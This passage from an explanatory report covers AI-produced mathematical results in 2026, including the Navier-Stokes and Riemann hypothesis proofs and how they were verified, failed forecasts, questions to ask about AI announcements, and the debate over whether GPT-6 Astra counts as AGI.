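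**Navier-Stokes.** Also in September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down in a finite time under the Navier-Stokes equations, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's proof produces such a breakdown by applying a smooth outside force. The official wording allows such a force, so Scientific American concluded that the problem was solved as written, but not in the form many experts have in mind. They want to know what happens without an outside force, and the proof may not extend to that case.

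The approach also drew on the forcing method that Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had developed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the same approach with Alpöge, insisted that Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba deserve the credit for the key ideas. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because of Alpöge's employer. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

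UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI's proof still hasn't been verified as firmly as the Riemann proof described below. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown without any outside force. If correct, it would answer the question experts care about. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted soon afterwards that their proof depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

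On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier-Stokes proof. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, The Next Web reported. Confirming them all could take some time, as Engadget noted in *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Unlike a single famous result, a batch this large can be checked by sampling. Mathematicians could draw 50 of the unformalised manuscripts at random and read them closely. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors among the unformalised manuscripts would probably be below about 6%. They would also need to search the literature for each result, as the Erdős episode showed.

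### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. Datta (2026) explains in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that there are 78,498 primes below a million, while Carl Friedrich Gauss's method gives about 78,627, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted, which is 1,000 for a million. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, an infinite sum closely linked to the primes. Under the hypothesis, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones.

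On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "working with Claude". He released the argument as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. He said the method also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a family of related functions.

**The checks.** A Lean check shows that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to make sure that this statement is the famous problem. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, announced on 21 November that they had full confidence in the proof. Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, gives four reasons:

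- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which existed before the proof.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using more than one checker matters because Lean, like any software, has had bugs. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

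Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a separate log. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they depend on no added unproved assumptions. His log also covers the generalized version, but only for the functions that Alpöge named. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that some additional checks were still running on 22 November, but none of the completed ones had found an error.

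This is much stronger evidence than any other case here had within a day of the announcement. Anthropic had gone public on the stock market the day before, so it had a large interest in good news. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it. His motives don't matter to whether the theorem is true, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks.

The evidence on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is weaker, because it comes mainly from Alpöge's note. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge chose the general approach, which was to combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified version of the problem and replace the calculus technique with a long chain of transformations. Claude then proposed how long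 the chain had to be and supplied many other steps. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

The work also built on a rival's results. Alpöge's timeline, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it, runs from a result related to Stepanov's method, which OpenAI announced on 6 October, to the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. An earlier attempt with less human direction had produced much less. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to resolve the hypothesis, had failed but had proved something new about the zeta function's zeros. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and that staff contributed little more than encouragement. The two attempts differ in model version, published mathematics and human guidance,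 so nobody can say how much of the later success was due to Alpöge.

He used an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the published documents don't contain a procedure that someone with an ordinary subscription could follow. So although the theorem is easy to verify, what Claude reportedly did is as hard to reproduce as the results in Microsoft's *Sparks* paper.

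The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result, though getting it from an AI system left him a little dissatisfied. As he pointed out, nobody yet understands the whole argument. Much of its code may be unnecessary. Datta reports that one team has compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects mathematicians can produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

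Many outlets reported that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Alpöge said on 23 November that this number was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, a summary of a WIRED Japan article. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* repeated the number as fact in December.

The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. It later moved the problem to a list of active ones, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, but this summary credits the proof to the wrong mathematician. If the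 move did happen, it means a review has begun, although the headline suggests that the institute has accepted the solution.

### Sceptical forecasts that failed

Very few people expected this proof in 2026. About five weeks before it appeared, Tao said the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". Forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. The mathematician Daniel Litt lost an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, when asked about the chance of success within 40 days, put it at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

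The olympiad gold medals had surprised forecasters too. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning one by the end of 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, said at least 16%. A single result can't show that 8% was wrong, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in 12. Several surprises in the same direction are better evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics.

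Some sceptical statements only look refuted. In August, Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from the approaches in Claude's earlier result to the hypothesis itself. The November proof appears to have taken a different route, so he may have been right. People are also more likely to repeat a forecast that failed spectacularly than one that quietly held up, so a list of failed forecasts can't show how often sceptics are wrong.

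Forecasters can overreact too. Within about a week of the proof, the probability on a betting market that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Clay problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, called this an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low.

### Questions to ask about an announcement

Five questions would have exposed most of the problems in these cases:

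1. **Was the test held out?** For an open problem, this means asking whether someone had already published the answer.
2. **Who ran the test, and who graded it?** A company can run its own test fairly, but outsiders need the answers or the proof to check the grading.
3. **Which model and harness produced the result?** If the model is unreleased, the result isn't evidence about the product on sale.
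4. **What did it cost?** The figure should include failed attempts.
5. **What did people contribute?** They may have chosen the problem, suggested the method, supplied unpublished data or picked the best of many answers.

The table applies the questions to three of the cases:

| Question | o3 on FrontierMath | Google's olympiad gold | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out? | No, OpenAI had access to most of the problems | Yes, the problems were new | No accepted proof existed |
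| Who ran and checked it? | OpenAI, then Epoch AI on the released model | Google ran it, olympiad coordinators graded it | Alpöge ran it, many outsiders checked it |
| Model | Pre-release version | Unreleased version of Gemini | Internal version of Claude |
| Cost | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not publicly known |
| Human contribution | No known help with the problems | General hints and a collection of worked solutions | The approach and continuing guidance |

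The effect of a bad answer depends on the claim. Leaked questions or a generous grader can make a benchmark score worthless. A proof checked by independent software remains correct however much help the model had, but the amount of help still determines how much of the achievement belongs to the AI. None of the three columns includes costs, so these results don't show whether using AI for the mathematics was cheaper than paying people.

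## Do the systems of 2026 count as AGI?

Researchers and executives gave opposite answers to this question in 2026 from much the same evidence. They disagree mainly about what AGI requires. GPT-6 Astra, the system at the centre of the dispute, meets one of the five definitions applied below and fails another. No published test settles whether it meets the other three.

### The case in *Nature*

In February, *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego. The four, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, argue that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards.

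Johnson, who summarised the comment for the university, explains that they look for breadth (abilities in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those fields). They don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or abilities beyond the human range. They consider three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
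- **Expert level:** olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

In their view, leading models had already reached the expert level, and it would be unfair to demand breakthroughs that we don't expect of individual people. They also think industry leaders have confused the issue by setting standards based on profit, such as perfect reliability.

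Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because predicting text also takes knowledge of the world. People are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage can still do maths or play chess. His argument helps explain why language models can attempt almost anything, but it doesn't show that they do it well.

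### The claims about Astra

At Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", without saying where that threshold lies.

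Brockman was excited mainly because Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Earlier models needed a purpose-built connection to each program, and many programs don't offer one. This is a gain in generality, because one system can attempt more tasks.

Three days later, in September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived with Astra, but he didn't define AGI. He had already announced its arrival in March. As Fortune (2026) reported, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him then when an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company had to keep its value. As a definition of AGI, this is odd, since a system could be good at business and little else, but one can at least look for such a company.

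Both men have an interest in the claim. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang said Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000, and that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. Brockman's company, OpenAI, sells Astra and depends on Nvidia for chips. It can also talk about AGI more freely than it could a year earlier, because its new contract with Microsoft no longer appears to tie any payments to a verified declaration of AGI.

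The research and advisory firm Forrester did give a definition, which it had published 13 months before Astra. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Its analysts credit Astra with tool-building because it wrote its own code libraries while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. They say it barely meets the learning criterion, since it loses what it has learned when a run ends, and they call collaboration "the thin leg". They conclude that Astra is "competent AGI", the first of four stages.

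Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance, but the first stage sets a low bar. It requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is closer to the usual meaning of narrow AI than of general AI. The stage also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and the games aren't evidence of that. Forrester also has a commercial interest, since its post ends by inviting clients to book a session about what AGI means for their plans.

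### Those who say no, or not yet

The AGI Society, which runs the conference series that Ben Goertzel helped to start, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found strong results in several areas, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra in many of the others. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, for example, it had only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also didn't credit Astra with OpenAI's proposed Navier-Stokes proof, because a different model had produced it. According to the technology news site Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra has reached AGI. Diario TI also warns that the absence of a test doesn't prove that Astra would fail it.

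Marcus goes further, dismissing Huang's post as offering "no evidence and no definitions". Some months before Astra's release, Marcus (2026) predicted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that AGI would not arrive this decade. He shares a definition that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave in January, under which AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart. Hassabis also included physical skill. Marcus has a stake in the question too, since he has a public bet against rapid progress and a long record as a critic.

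*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) quotes Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, as saying he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Walsh was making a prediction rather than reporting a test result, but it is easy to check, and a single such failure would confirm it. Whether that failure would also show that Astra isn't AGI depends on how many gaps the definition of AGI allows.

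Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Only the second point counts against calling Astra AGI, because a system doesn't have to exceed human abilities to be AGI.

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do, from "full AGI", which could also match the achievements of exceptional people. A system that proved great theorems but failed at things nearly everyone can do would therefore not even be minimal AGI. In September, Legg said that it was premature to declare AGI but that he was still comfortable with his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

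Hassabis told an interviewer in October that AGI was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. In April he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve. Google competes with OpenAI, so both men have a reason to deny that a rival reached AGI first, but independent testers have also found the gaps Hassabis named.

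Ethan Mollick came closest to saying that a 2026 system counts as AGI, judging Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. In one of his tests, the model turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console at the first attempt, apparently without public instructions. In another, he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year. The model screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sales staff. His definition makes the claim clear enough to discuss, but he chose the tasks and judged the results himself, and an impressive business plan isn't evidence that the business will make money.

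### Do people's gaps excuse a machine's?

Chen and colleagues are right that nobody can do everything. Hassabis's definition would exclude every person, because no one is a great physicist, composer and athlete at once. They also argue that a definition shouldn't require a body, because paralysis didn't make Stephen Hawking less intelligent.

Memory is a harder case because the answer depends on what AGI means. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet he still scored above average on an intelligence test. If he had general intelligence, GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories can't by itself prove that GPT-5 lacks it. But Molaison needed care for the rest of his life, and no employer could have trained him for a new profession. The same gap is therefore compatible with AGI if the term means having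 general intelligence, but a serious obstacle if it means taking over people's work, as it did for Gubrud and does in OpenAI's Charter.

Chen and colleagues judge models by the sort of evidence we use for people, but that evidence relies on abilities tending to occur together, as they do in people. An olympiad medallist can almost certainly remember this morning's conversation and follow the plot of a film. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage. Success at expert tasks is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person, so testers also need to check tasks that people find easy.

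People can also close many of their gaps. Someone who has never studied calculus can usually learn some in a year and remember it from one day to the next. After release, a model normally keeps what it learns only if software saves it as notes.

### Is the question badly posed?

Marcus's complaint about missing definitions applies to Brockman as much as to Huang. People can safely use a vague word without defining it when the case is clear, as when they call a 2.2-metre basketball player tall. Astra isn't a clear case of AGI because it doesn't meet every serious definition of the term.

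Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how far the definitions diverge by testing one claim against several of them. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks:

| What the definition measures | Is the claim supported? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of capability levels | No |
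| A profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided, for lack of evidence |

The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result has since weakened the verdict on learning. Aguilera Briones also argues that better systems won't end the dispute by themselves, because the definitions reflect different views of what matters. That seems right for now, but a system that met all the definitions would leave much less to argue about.

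Other critics object to how the term AGI is defined or used. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned in Information Age why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence, since it leaves out care and ethical judgement. She doesn't think Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that Chen and colleagues shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The distinction matters because a reader could accept that language models have general intelligence in the everyday sense and still doubt that they can do most people's jobs.

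Sam Altman has called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports, even as OpenAI's president was announcing the AGI era. When a claim uses an undefined term, readers can rely only on the speaker's judgement, so the speaker's interests matter a great deal. They matter much less when anyone can check the claim, as with a computer-verified proof.

### Breadth without reliability

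Critics also argue that a system that can attempt almost anything but often fails isn't at human level. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too, and we still call them intelligent. This answers critics who demand perfection, but not those who ask only that a system be as reliable as an ordinary professional.

The critics' best evidence comes from Naam, who estimated that OpenAI's systems complete 16-minute tasks with 80% success. Any competent researcher can handle much longer tasks.

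Estimates of how often Astra invents facts show how hard it is to measure reliability. OpenAI's own test put the rate at 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%, down from 92%, according to Live Science. Both tests show that Astra improved, but their results are so far apart that they must be measuring different things. Neither figure is a safe guide to everyday use, and OpenAI itself warns that its results may differ from what people see in ChatGPT, according to Diario TI.

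To compare a model's reliability with a person's, evaluators would have to ask people to repeat the same tasks under the same conditions. Until they do, the objection is strong against claims that AI can replace workers, but weaker against the claim in *Nature*, which includes no reliability threshold.

### Five definitions applied to Astra

Several companies have released newer models, but Astra is the best documented because ARC Prize, Artificial Analysis and the AGI Society have all examined it or its results.

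| Definition | What it requires | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth, with expert-level performance in several fields | Met | They judged earlier models to qualify, and Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | The level of a median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Untested | OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but these aren't a broad comparison with skilled adults |
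| Hendrycks and colleagues | The level of a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | Untested | The published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5; Astra would probably lose points for memory |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Untested | Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, but only in small games |
| OpenAI's Charter | High autonomy, and better results than people at most economically valuable work | Not met | Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and can't do physical work by itself |

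The verdict of "met" is the easiest to dispute, because Chen and colleagues set no pass mark for creative or practical reasoning. Someone who thinks Astra's practical reasoning is poor could accept every score and still reject the verdict. The verdict on the Charter would be less clear if OpenAI counted only work done at a computer, but a score of 41.4% on business workflows would still be weak evidence of success.

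The gap for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would be the easiest to fill, since anyone can give a model their tests by hand. Placing Astra on the *Levels of AGI* grid would be much harder and more expensive, because evaluators would need to agree on a wide range of tasks and then pay skilled adults to do them.

### From the Riemann proof to superintelligence

On 22 November, two days after Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk went beyond AGI and posted that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He also welcomed people to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and greatly speeds up technological change. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't name the model or present specific evidence, though the day before he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence.

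Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning cars that can drive themselves in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies like Musk's have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

NDTV (2026) collected some of the replies. One user pointed out that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. This is a fair objection to the 20-hour figure, because a learner driver already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. Another said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers, so the "level-5" label was irrelevant. Waymo's safety record supports the first part of that reply, but only in the areas where it operates, and level 5 requires driving everywhere.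 A third compared LeCun to people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", a weakness that was later overcome.

LeCun's examples are good evidence that AI as a whole still lacks common physical skills. They are weaker evidence about Claude, which wasn't designed to drive cars, and they don't count against claims of AGI under definitions that leave out physical tasks. LeCun and Musk both have a stake in the argument. LeCun now runs a company developing an alternative to language models, and Musk sells AI models and cars with driver-assistance software.

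Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a fuller argument for superintelligence. According to Hindustan Times, he called the Riemann hypothesis the peak of intellectual accomplishment and inventing the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. He reasons that if AI can solve the hardest problem, a lack of raw intelligence can't be what holds it back elsewhere. It may still need knowledge of a field, context and practical know-how. Meta's best model ranked below several rivals' at the time, so Wang wasn't promoting his own product, though Meta gains if investors believe superintelligence is near.

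His argument assumes that problems fall on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that can solve the hardest can solve the rest. Deep Blue showed that what is hard for people may be a poor guide to what is hard for machines. Mathematics also has the advantage that software can check formal proofs. When METR asked models to design AI evaluations, they produced nothing its staff found useful, though that task is surely easier for people than proving the Riemann hypothesis. However, METR may not have tested the version of Claude that Alpöge used.

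Wang's concession about context and know-how also weakens his conclusion. A system that lacks them can't do the work, whether or not we call what is missing "intelligence". His claim that models will soon be able to automate all of AI research is easier to check. In October, by METR's assessment, Anthropic was still using AI mainly to assist its researchers.
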